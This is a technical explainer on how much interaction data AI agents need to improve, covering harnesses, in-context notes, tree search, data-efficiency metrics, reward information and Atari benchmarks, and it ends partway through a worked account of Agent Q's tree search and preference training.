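# How much interaction data AI agents need to improve their own performance

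## What interaction data is and where an agent keeps what it learns

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by clicking on a web page, running a program or sending a message. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a website, a folder of code or a game. Interaction data is the record of what happened when the agent acted in its environment, including failures. An agent can use that record to do better next time, and agents differ greatly in how much of it they need.

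*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration other than the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what information the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run must stop. It helps to distinguish the model from the harness because both can change with experience.

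### One booking from start to finish

In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reserve tables on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site. Each run starts with a browser on the site's home page and an instruction, such as to book a table for four at Cecconi's at 7 pm on May 22. The harness turns the page into text and highlights the parts that can be clicked. The model reads this text, writes a plan and a thought about what to do next, and then issues one command: click an element, type text, scroll, go to an address, or ask the user for help. The browser carries out the command and returns a new page. A step is one action plus the environment's response.

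A booking on OpenTable took 13.9 steps on average, about double the 6.8 on WebShop, a simulated shop where the same researchers also tested their method. Some of the extra steps come from things the agent can only find out by using the site. The restaurant may be in a different city from the browser's default, or the seven o'clock table may be gone, in which case the agent has to pick the nearest free slot.

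An attempt is one complete try, from the instruction to success or failure; papers also use "episode", "trial" or "rollout". The full record of an attempt is its trajectory. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, write a trajectory as an alternating series of observations *o* and actions *a*:

τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)

The probability of any particular trajectory then splits into two kinds of factor:

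p(τ) = p(o₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and π is its policy, the probability that it picks a given action after that history. Learning can change only π. The remaining factors describe the environment, such as how OpenTable reacts to a click, and an agent that does not already know them has to discover them by clicking.

The model's input usually includes only part of the trajectory. A single web page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), so the harness in *Agent Q* gives the model its own past output and the current page, but not the earlier pages.

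Each attempt ends with a reward, a number for how well it went. For bookings it was 1 or 0. A second model that can read images, GPT-4-V, looked at a screenshot of the last page and a condensed history to check the date and time, the party size, the user's details, and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. If any of the four was wrong, the reward was 0. An agent whose only mistake was booking two seats instead of four therefore scored the same as one that never found the restaurant, and the score didn't show which step went wrong. Such a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. The trajectory holds about fourteen pages of evidence about how the site behaves, so an agent that can learn from those pages has far more information than one that learns only from the reward.

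### Places where the lesson can go

Suppose the booking fails because the site resets the party size whenever someone changes the date. Where could the agent keep what it learned from this one failure?

Existing classifications overlap but differ in places. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts that experience can change into the model, its context, its tools and the architecture that connects them. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company LangChain, has three layers: model, harness and context. The survey puts prompts under context, while the post counts them as part of the harness if they are always present. For counting attempts, three places matter: the weights, the context (or a notebook that feeds it), and the agent's own instructions and code. The fourth case that matters is an agent that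 stores nothing and just searches harder during the task.

The weights are the model's stored parameters, and only training changes them. When the only signal is a reward, the standard method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. An agent learns the party-size lesson slowly this way, because it has to both make the mistake and avoid it in enough attempts for the 0s and 1s to correlate with the step responsible. In experiments by Gou and colleagues, reinforcement learning ended with lower scores despite using at least 9.6 times as many attempts as a method that first let the model read its earlier attempts and then trained the improved behaviour into the weights. This suggests that reinforcement learning needs so many attempts because it learns from reward alone, rather than because it changes the weights.

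An agent needs no reminder of a lesson stored in its weights. The lesson can also help with other tasks, since the same weights handle all of them, but the benefit may be modest. On 494 software tasks that Gou and colleagues had excluded from practice, the success rate on a single try rose from 4.62% to 8.84%. Lessons stored in the weights can also be lost. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained facts about a user into a model and found that it did well on recent facts, lost older ones, and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. The study tested facts rather than skills, so the result may not fully apply to an agent's know-how.

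The context is the text a model can read while it acts. If it includes the record of the failed booking, which shows the party size jumping back to two, the model can avoid the problem on the next try. This is called in-context learning, and it needs the fewest attempts of any kind of improvement, since one failure may be enough. The improvement is lost when the text is gone, unless the harness saves notes to a file and puts them back in the context later.

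The agent has to process the text in its notebook on every turn, as *Route to Remember* points out, and *Externalise the Memory* (2026) adds that the stored experience keeps growing while the weights stay the same size. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) accept a million tokens, but the experience that Gou and colleagues collected typically came to more than 80,000 tokens for a single task, so about twelve tasks would fill even that. Agents therefore summarise their experience, which may also help them apply it to new tasks. *REM* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that abstract notes about procedure carry over to new tasks more reliably than detailed trajectories do. For example, "read the form again before submitting" is useful almost anywhere, unlike "changing the date resets the party size", which is specific to OpenTable.

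Some researchers object to calling any of this learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that the model reading the notebook is the same frozen model every session, and that when a task calls for old skills in a new combination, it falls back on what it could already do. On this view, records of single events belong in a notebook, durable rules that hold regardless of context belong in the weights or some other trained component, and skills can go in either. The paper argues for this view but doesn't measure it. The objection matters little when counting attempts, since a table booked with the help of a note still counts as a success, but it matters more when asking whether notes from one task will help with a quite different one.

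The agent can also rewrite its own harness. For the party-size problem, it might add an instruction, or a few lines of code that re-read the form before the final click. The edit becomes part of the program, so it applies to every later run without anyone having to look up the right note. This also means that a bad edit affects every later run. One failure may be enough to suggest a change, but testing whether the changed agent is better takes a fresh batch of attempts, and each further change needs another batch.

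Changing the software around a model can improve an agent's performance, at least when people make the changes. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes while keeping the model, GPT-4o, fixed. Success on 155 web tasks rose from 47.7% to 53.6% when the software offered the model only the types of action possible on the current page and rejected invalid actions before the browser tried them.

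### Online search, which leaves nothing behind

Online search means trying and comparing several actions in the live environment during a task before settling on one. For example, an agent clicks on one restaurant page, judges how promising the result is, then goes back and clicks on another to compare. Typing a question into a search engine is an ordinary action to get information, not online search in this sense.

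*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to realistic copies of websites. A language model proposes up to five candidate actions, and the harness executes them in the browser. A model then scores the pages reached, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a finished task, and the search continues from the page with the highest score. To return to an earlier page after a dead end, the harness resets the environment and replays the actions that led to that page.

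All of those clicks, including replays, are interaction with the environment, so search uses interaction data even though it trains nothing. It improves success on the current task. On 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues raised the success rate from 24.5% without search to 37.0% when the agent could expand up to 20 pages before committing to a move, which required up to 20 times as many calls to the model. Dihan and colleagues instead limited the number of steps for the whole task, and success rose from 24.4% with 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. On the smaller set of 155 tasks, their full system generated 31.3 actions per task, though it did not execute all of them, compared with 9.3 for a plain agent.

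The benefit of a search is lost once the task ends, because the agent's weights haven't changed and it has saved no notes. Tomorrow's booking at the same restaurant will take just as much searching, unless someone keeps the trajectories and trains the agent on them. Putta and colleagues used the good and bad branches of their searches as training data, and their agent's success rate on bookings rose from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of data collection.

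Search also assumes that the agent can go back. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) mentions sending an email, executing a financial trade and administering a medication as actions that break this assumption. Similarly, a restaurant-booking agent can look at six dates with little consequence, but if it confirms a reservation on two branches, it books two tables. Dihan and colleagues therefore separate safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones that change what the server or browser stores. After a destructive action, their system discards the earlier branches and restarts the search from its current state.

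### What the agent knew before its first attempt

Each of these agents starts with a model that its developers have already pretrained, which means they trained it to predict enormous quantities of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The experience that Gou and colleagues collected across 749 software tasks came to 61.7 million tokens, about 500,000 times less. Gou and colleagues used different models, so this comparison shows only the difference in scale.

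After pretraining, DeepSeek trained specialist versions of the model for areas including mathematics, coding and agent tasks, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, and merged them into one model. Such a model has already practised agent tasks before anyone starts counting its attempts.

So "learned from 20 attempts" always means 20 attempts on top of all that. The booking agent already knows what a restaurant is and that 7 pm is in the evening, so it needs the attempts mostly to learn how one particular website works.

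How much an agent has left to learn from interaction depends on the model. Putta and colleagues first tried xLAM-v0.1-r, which succeeded on 28.6% of tasks in the simulated shop but none on OpenTable. Llama 3 70B, which they used instead, completed 18.6% of bookings before any practice. The two models differ in more than their pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but it does show that the number of attempts needed depends on the starting success rate. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs on average 1/p attempts to get its first success, which is between five and six attempts at 18.6% and a hundred at 1%. At zero, the agent never succeeds, so reinforcement learning from a 0-or-1 reward has no successes to reinforce. A small number of attempts can therefore reflect a strong starting model as much as a good learning method.

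### Why the number of attempts matters

In some settings, the number of attempts an agent needs hardly matters. A program can play Go against itself millions of times, and wasted attempts use up only computing. Gou and colleagues contrast this with testing a proposed battery material, which may require making and measuring it in a laboratory, and with judging a legal analysis, which may take a qualified lawyer's time. If a laboratory can run one test a day, 20 attempts take less than three weeks, while a method that needs 9.6 times as many takes over six months to learn the same thing.

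Other attempts are quick but hard to undo. For example, resetting the browser does not refund a payment. Putta and colleagues warn that their agent could make many mistakes while it explores, and that mistakes in emails, payments or official filings may be difficult to reverse, which limits the websites where anyone could safely use it.

*Beyond Scaling*, a May 2026 survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues, argues that trial and error in a live environment is not "free data". It uses up steps and tool calls, it can require a person to check the outcome, and the results go stale. When a site redesigns its booking form, the old trajectories describe a page that no longer exists, and the agent may have to collect new ones. This is a bigger problem for an agent that needs thousands of attempts than for one that needs twenty, because the site may be redesigned again before the agent has finished.

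## How data efficiency is measured across tasks

A learning curve plots how well an agent performs against how much interaction data it has used. For a booking agent, the vertical axis might be the percentage of test bookings that succeed, and the horizontal axis the number of practice bookings. A data-efficient agent's curve rises early.

In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on a single school maths problem, with one attempt per round. The success rate on that problem rose from about 10% to 100% in about 200 rounds and then stayed flat. On a separate set of test problems, it rose from about 2% to about 40% and flattened at about the same time. Part of the gain on the test problems may come from learning to format answers rather than from better maths, since a model can fail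 by writing its answer in a form the grader doesn't accept.

### Three numbers from one curve

Write S(n) for an agent's score after n attempts. Researchers usually boil the curve down to one of these:

- The attempts needed to reach a set score. N(s) is the smallest number of attempts after which the score is at least s.
- The score after a fixed budget, which is S(n) for some n chosen in advance.
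- The ratio of two methods' budgets at equal score, N_B(s) / N_A(s). If it is 10, method B needs ten times as many attempts as method A to do equally well.

These can rank the same two methods differently. Here are two invented curves, one for an agent that keeps notes and one for an agent that trains its weights:

| Attempts | 0 | 10 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with notes | 20% | 40% | 50% | 52% | 53% | 54% |
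| Agent that trains | 20% | 21% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

The agent with notes reaches 40% in 10 attempts and the agent that trains takes 300, so notes are 30 times as efficient at that score. At 50%, they are only 5 times as efficient (100 attempts against 500). At 60%, the ratio is undefined because the agent with notes hasn't reached that score and perhaps never will. After 1,000 attempts, the agent that trains is ahead by 11 points. An honest comparison from this table could therefore favor either method, depending on the score or number of attempts chosen.

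Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how long they are trained. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compares its own training method, SDPO, with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. On biology questions, a model's score rose from 30.8% to 50.6% after an hour of SDPO, but only to 35.1% after an hour of GRPO. After five hours, GRPO led 59.9% to 56.8%. These comparisons are based on computing time rather than the number of attempts. On programming problems, where the paper also compares attempts, SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many.

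*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) argues for fixing a score and counting the data needed to reach it. It defines sample efficiency, another name for data efficiency, as 1 divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach that score, where a sample is one step. An algorithm that needs half the samples is then twice as efficient. It is much less clear that an agent with twice the score is twice as good, because the last few points may be far harder to gain than the first few. However, someone has to choose the target score, and a low target favours whichever method improves fastest early on, as the invented curves show.

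Researchers also use variants for particular settings. Relative Human Action Efficiency, for example, compares how many actions an agent and a person take in an unfamiliar game. Another variant measures the share of an in-context performance gain that a model retains after training.

### What goes into the count

Most disagreements about data efficiency probably come from counting data differently. In a hypothetical project, the developers announce that their agent learns a web task from 20 examples. They mean 20 successful attempts, which took 100 attempts to collect because the agent began with a 20% success rate. The project had 50 tasks, so the agent made 5,000 attempts in all. The developers tried four other training settings before the one they reported, each with fresh attempts, which brings the total to 25,000. At 14 steps per attempt, the agent took 350,000 steps, so 20 examples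 per task and 350,000 steps in total are both accurate figures for the project.

When tasks differ in length, counting steps and counting attempts give different measures of how much data an agent used. The same number of attempts takes about twice as many steps on OpenTable as in the simulated shop. Attempts are the natural unit when each one is a laboratory experiment, but steps are better when the concern is load on a website.

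Failed attempts are easy to leave out when counting interaction data because some methods discard them and train only on successes. But the website still had to process those attempts, and any payments or emails they involved were still sent. At the booking agent's initial success rate of 18.6%, collecting 100 successes takes about 540 attempts.

Dorner points out that published counts usually cover only the final training run, so they also omit the data used to find the right settings. For example, the developers of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the strategy game Dota 2, kept changing its network during the original training run. When they repeated the training with the finished design, it took less than a third as long. Hübotter and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by its accuracy after five hours. This is a normal and fair way to compare two methods, but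 someone who wants to use the better one on a new task may have to repeat that search.

Reported totals sometimes leave out an agent's early interaction data. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares game-playing agents with people, and one of its agents is EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of a game and plans with it. The researchers gave this agent warm-up levels for each game and searched extensively for good settings game by game. They recorded the warm-up steps separately and left them out of the totals they plotted for comparison with people. One argument for leaving them out is that people also come to a new game with years of practice at other things. Still, a reader who looks only at the plotted total would underestimate how much play the agent needed.

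*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) improves a web agent without retraining the model that operates the browser. At each step, the model proposes three actions, and a small separate network picks the one it predicts will lead to success. This raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, from 38.8% to 55.7% on live websites. The paper describes this as improvement "at inference", meaning while the agent is working, but the small network was trained on 15,112 attempts collected with that model. Counting only data used to retrain the large model would put the data requirement at zero and leave out these attempts.

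Online search during the test should also be counted, because the agent interacts with the live environment again for every task. An agent that practises once and then acts directly may use less data over a year than one that never practises and searches every time, depending on how often the task comes up. If practice takes 1,000 steps and saves 10 steps per booking, the steps saved equal the steps spent on practice after 100 bookings.

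Data efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into samples, labels and interactions, where labels are judgements or corrections that someone has to supply. A method can reduce one by using more of another. For instance, an agent might need fewer attempts because an expert comments on each one, which makes it less efficient if the expert's time is the scarce resource.

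A score on practised tasks can't show how much data the agent would need to learn the next task. Testing the agent on held-out tasks, which it never practised, partly addresses this. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model OLMo learned its one practice problem about as well as Llama did, but its scores on the test problems did not improve in the same way. Practice scores alone would not have shown this difference. Hu and colleagues also found that among runs of the same model, those that learned the practice problem faster did not reliably do better on the test problems.

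### How much of a score is luck

Every point on a learning curve comes from a limited number of tests. If an agent's true success rate is p and its developers test it n times, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For the booking agent's 81.7%, on 100 tests:

1.96 × √(0.817 × 0.183 / 100) ≈ 0.076

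A success rate just over 80% on 100 tests has an uncertainty of about 7.6 percentage points either way, or a range of roughly 74% to 89%. Narrowing that to 2 points would take more than 1,400 tests, since halving the error takes four times as many. The uncertainty is larger when comparing two agents. If both succeed on about 80% of 100 tests, their success rates have to differ by about 11 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

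Dorner mentions a further problem with counting the attempts needed to reach a set score. Scores fluctuate during training, so an agent may first reach the target by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 45% and the target is 50%. On a test of 100 attempts, it will score 50% or more over one time in six. If the developers test it at five points during training and report the first score that meets the target, they will more likely than not credit the agent with a success rate it never had.

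The formula also accounts only for random variation in testing. Training results vary too, because the agent explores at random and may or may not find something useful early. Hu and colleagues ran the same training five times and got test scores that differed by about 10 points. The spread can be very large in games. *NASDAQ* (2026), which compares several game-playing methods over five runs each, reports an average score of 180 for one method in the game Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432.

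Testing on more tasks makes it easier to tell a real gain from chance. Biré and colleagues ran their agents three times on 590 tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the model, success rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, with an error of about one point on each figure, so the 6.4-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On 100 tasks, the same gain would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

### What a success-or-failure reward can teach

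A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and often much less. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and an outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so that surprising outcomes carry more. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the average per attempt is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When an agent succeeds 50% of the time, the outcome of each attempt provides an average of exactly 1 bit of information. The average is about 0.69 bits at the booking agent's initial success rate of 18.6%, and about 0.08 bits at 1%. It is so low at 1% because 99 in 100 attempts end in an expected failure, which provides only about 0.014 bits, although a success provides 6.6 bits. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets about 0.08 bits per attempt.

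At a 1% success rate, an agent needs 100 attempts on average to get its first success, but it can need many more. It has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts.

This is a particular problem for GRPO. It makes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and makes the actions in the above-average attempts more likely. As Hübotter and colleagues note, if every attempt in the group fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In groups of eight, this would happen 19% of the time at a success rate of 18.6%, and 92% of the time at 1%. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves that, for tasks with one correct answer, the size of the training update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The update is therefore about 25 times smaller at a success rate of 1% than at 50%.

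Training on a problem that a model rarely solves may also make the model worse. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on a problem it solved less than 5% of the time, its scores on the test problems could drop sharply. Difficulty made little difference between problems solved about 5% of the time and the easier ones. This suggests that developers need to make sure an agent succeeds at least about 5% of the time, but don't have to tune difficulty very finely beyond that.

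*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the most information a model could absorb over a whole training run, at one bit per attempt. The company's own run on maths problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which gives at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. A small part of the model should be enough to hold so little information, and Thinking Machines tested this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. On maths problems, even the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, learned as well as the full model did. This result is consistent with the bound, which doesn't depend on experiment.

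On long tasks, a model gets very little reward information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model completed half the time. A model might write about a million tokens in one attempt, though that figure is a guess, and would get less than one bit of reward information for all of them.

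#### Why few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works well on language models, even though a reward provides far fewer bits of information than predicting text does. Strong gains can appear after as few as ten rounds of training, each with many attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that this is possible because all the bits from a reward are about success at the task, while most of the bits from predicting text are about other things, such as which word comes next in the middle of a sentence.

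Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of about a million. So if a pretrained model already has the right behaviour among its options and only has to learn to prefer it, a few dozen informative attempts might in principle be enough. If it has to build the behaviour from nothing, there are far too many options for that. The post concludes that reinforcement learning suits tasks where the model needs only a small change, and that it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. The arithmetic seems right to me, but the "options" are a simplification, since training doesn't pick from a list.

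The bound also covers only the reward, and an agent sees much more than that. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models on written criticism as well as rewards. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, uses the error messages from failed programs, which might report a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. The model writes a program, then rereads it with the error message in its context. SDPO compares the probability the model gives each token with and without the message, and training lowers the probability of tokens that the message makes less likely. This takes no extra attempts, and the model can learn from a group in which every attempt failed.

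SDPO finished at 48.8% on programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On very hard problems, which the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 tries, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions. An error message isn't always this useful. A web page that only reloads after a failed booking may carry hardly more information than a score of 0.

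### Atari games, the longest record

Researchers have measured data efficiency on Atari console games for longer than on almost anything else. In 2015, DeepMind published results for DQN (deep Q-network), which learned each game from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play. Later systems used even more, and Dorner found that the total had reached 90 billion frames per game, or more than 47 years of play, because simulated play had become so easy to generate that there was little reason to limit it.

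The Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2020, sets a fixed limit on interaction data. According to *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), an agent gets 400,000 frames in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. DQN used 500 times as much. An agent that learns all 26 games takes 2.6 million steps in total, and it normally starts each game from scratch.

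To compare games with different scoring, researchers convert each score to (agent − random) / (human − random), so that 0% is random play and 100% is the average of the human players. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) notes that those players practised under the same limits. The table lists some of the main results. The figures for SimPLe, the first system on the benchmark, are from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), and those for BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") are from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

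| System | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2020 | 33% | 13% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | about 190% | about 110% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 157% | 71% |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 180% | 105% |

Within about a year, the best agents trained on two hours of play went from far below the human average to above it. Progress since then is harder to judge, partly because it depends on which average is used. BBF has a higher mean than the method of Chen and colleagues but a lower median. A few games that are easy for these agents, such as Breakout and Boxing, produce very high scores that pull up the mean. Many researchers therefore prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. On that measure, the method of Chen and colleagues is slightly ahead of BBF, at 107% to 104.5%.

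It isn't clear that this is a record, because the comparison leaves out EfficientZero, whose median was already about as high in 2021, and its 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art in 2025. Both versions plan at every step inside a learned model of the game. This planning takes extra computation but no extra play, whereas online search on a website requires extra interaction with the site.

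An agent can also substitute computing for data by storing its past steps and training on each of them repeatedly. The number of training updates per step of play is its replay ratio. DQN's was 0.25, and BBF does best at 8. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) ran BBF at 2 to save computing, and its interquartile mean was 84%, well below the 104.5% in the other comparison. They then trained five networks together and averaged their predictions, which raised the score to 96% but took about eight times the computing. Making one network five times as large took 14 times the computing and lowered the score to 72%. All of these agents had the same two hours of play. However, Chen and colleagues found that in some games, reusing data at a replay ratio of 8 gave worse results than at a lower one.

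The human comparison has limits. The set of 26 games leaves out those that most need exploration or memory. Agents train and are tested on the same layouts. The games are also deterministic, meaning the same actions always have the same results, so memorising a good sequence can work. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels, using 200 levels for training and holding out others. There the agent trained for 25 million steps, 250 times as many as on Atari.

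Even among the 26 games, Freeway shows the problem of rare rewards. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. According to *DyMoDreamer*, an agent that moves at random will almost surely never score within the budget. *DyMoDreamer* got around this by making the agent's choices much less random in that game, so that it didn't wander back and forth. That is sensible, but it relies on human knowledge about Freeway that the count of 100,000 steps doesn't include.

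### How fast data efficiency has improved

Dorner's 2021 study is the main attempt to measure how fast data efficiency has improved. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames each algorithm needed to match DQN's final median score over 57 Atari games, then fitted an exponential curve to the lowest frame count achieved by each publication date. Data efficiency doubled about every 11 months. When the targets were the scores of three later algorithms, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months. For simulated robots, they ranged from 4 to 24 months, depending on the task and on whether the agent saw images or exact positions.

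These estimates rest on few data points and on graphs published by others. On the full set of 57 games, the record at the time of the study dated from 2018, so the smooth curve covers a period with no progress. Some of the improvement also came from researchers starting to care about data efficiency. Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, became more than ten times as data-efficient on a smaller set of games when researchers retuned its settings, largely by training more often on each frame. This gain is more than three doublings, and it needed no new algorithm. Dorner warns that gains of this kind may run out.

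No one appears to have updated Dorner's estimate, but BBF allows a rough check. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that BBF performed about on par, over 55 games, with systems trained on 500 times as much data. That is about nine doublings in the little over eight years between DQN in early 2015 and BBF in 2023, or one about every 11 months. The agreement with Dorner is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since this calculation uses only two points. The systems that BBF matched may also be newer than DQN, in which case data efficiency doubled faster.

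This rate cannot be applied directly to language-model agents. The Atari agents had to learn from scratch what a moving object is, and much of their progress came from getting more out of each frame. A language model has most of that general knowledge before its first attempt. Such a trend also cannot continue for long, even in games. Dorner calculated that if the fitted curve held for one task, teaching a simulated figure to walk, an agent would be able to learn it from a single step of experience within six and a half years.

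## Agent Q: booking restaurant tables after one day of practice

In August 2024, Putta and colleagues reported that their booking agent, Agent Q, had raised its success rate from 18.6% to 81.7% in a day. The result suggested that an agent built on a language model could learn to use a new website very quickly. MultiOn, which built the agent with researchers at Stanford, described the result in its *EOY Team and Business Updates* as "a 340% jump after just one day of autonomous data collection".

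The 340% is a relative increase, and it is large partly because the agent started low. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 62.6% of the bookings with no practice, and going from there to 81.7% would have been a relative increase of 31%.

Llama 3 70B, the model that Putta and colleagues trained, is long out of date, and researchers have since trained web agents in other ways. The result is still useful because Agent Q combined search, a critic and two kinds of training, and readers can estimate from the published scores how much each one added.

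### Several proposals for every page

Agent Q practises by searching. On each page, the model proposes a fixed number of different actions, K. A chess program can list every legal move, but a web agent can type any text into a text box, so the model has to choose which actions to consider. To keep the proposals from all being alike, Putta and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, and told the model to be creative, according to an earlier workshop version of the paper.

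The model then acts as a critic of its own proposals. The harness prompts the model to choose the action that would help the user most, removes that action from the list, and repeats this until all the proposals are ranked. Ranking five proposals takes four prompts. In a later online lesson, Putta and colleagues give an example in which the critic recommends opening OpenTable's home page, then searching for the restaurant by name, then setting the date and time.

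Proposing and ranking actions uses computing, but only the actions that the browser carries out on the website add to the interaction data.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The possible paths through a website form a tree. The first page is the root, each action leads to another page, and a finished or failed booking ends a branch. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, explores the tree by running attempts to the end and averaging the results. Koh and colleagues' search, by contrast, had a model guess how promising each page was as soon as the agent reached it.

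Each new attempt starts at the root and follows the most promising actions until it reaches a page where the tree has no branches yet. The model proposes actions there, with the critic's ranking guiding which to try, and the agent carries on as usual until the booking succeeds or fails. The rule for choosing a branch on the way down is UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. It picks the action with the highest value of

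Q(h, a) + c × √( ln N(h) / (1 + N(h′)) )

Here h is the current page together with the agent's history, and Q(h, a) is the average reward of the attempts that took action a from there. N(h) is the number of attempts that have passed through the page, and N(h′) is the number that went on to the page a leads to. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Without the bonus, the search could keep repeating the first action that happened to work and never find a better one.

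When the attempt ends, the reward R, 1 or 0, goes back up the tree. For every page and action on the path, the search updates the average and the count:

Q ← (Q × N + R) / (N + 1), then N ← N + 1

One finished booking therefore updates the estimates for several actions, which is one way this method gets more information from an attempt than just whether it succeeded.

### One page worked out by hand

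Suppose the agent is on a restaurant's page and has to book a table for May 22 at 7 pm, but the page shows today's date. The model has proposed three actions, and eight attempts have reached this page so far. All the numbers here are invented, and c is 1.

| Action | Tries | Successes | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the date menu | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| Aim for the date menu but click the wrong element | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
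| Click today's 7 pm slot | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

One attempt that included the misdirected click succeeded because the agent noticed the mistake and recovered. The click's average equals that of the correct action, but the search has tried it less often, so UCB1 picks it next. This time the agent gets lost and the booking fails. The average for the misdirected click drops to (0.50 × 2 + 0) / 3 = 0.33. After nine attempts through the page, the UCB1 totals are 1.16 for opening the date menu and 1.07 for the misdirected click, so the next attempt opens the date menu.

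Search alone would take many more attempts to show how bad the misdirected click is. This is where the critic helps. Before training, the system averages the two sources of evidence:

Q_mixed = α × Q_search + (1 − α) × Q_critic

Suppose α is 0.5 and the critic's first, second and third choices score 1, 0.5 and 0. The critic ranks the date menu first, today's slot second and the misdirected click third. Their mixed values are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0.17.

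The system compares every two actions it has tried on a page. If their values differ by more than a threshold, it stores them as a pair, with the better one marked as preferred and the worse one as rejected. With a threshold of 0.3, the mixed values give two pairs, and the date menu is the preferred action in both. The search values alone would also have given two pairs, but one would have taught the agent to prefer the misdirected click to today's slot, and neither would have taught it to avoid that click.

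The example is based on many cases Putta and colleagues found in which the agent meant to click a particular date or time but gave the wrong element number. The agent sometimes recovered, so the final reward did not reliably reflect the mistake, but the critic could easily mark it as bad.

### Training on preferred and rejected actions

The agent trains on the pairs using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed to train chatbots on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The usual method at the time was to train a separate reward model on those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores from that model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot.

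DPO skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result, that the best policy under such a penalty is the original policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(a | h) ∝ π_ref(a | h) × exp( r(h, a) / β )

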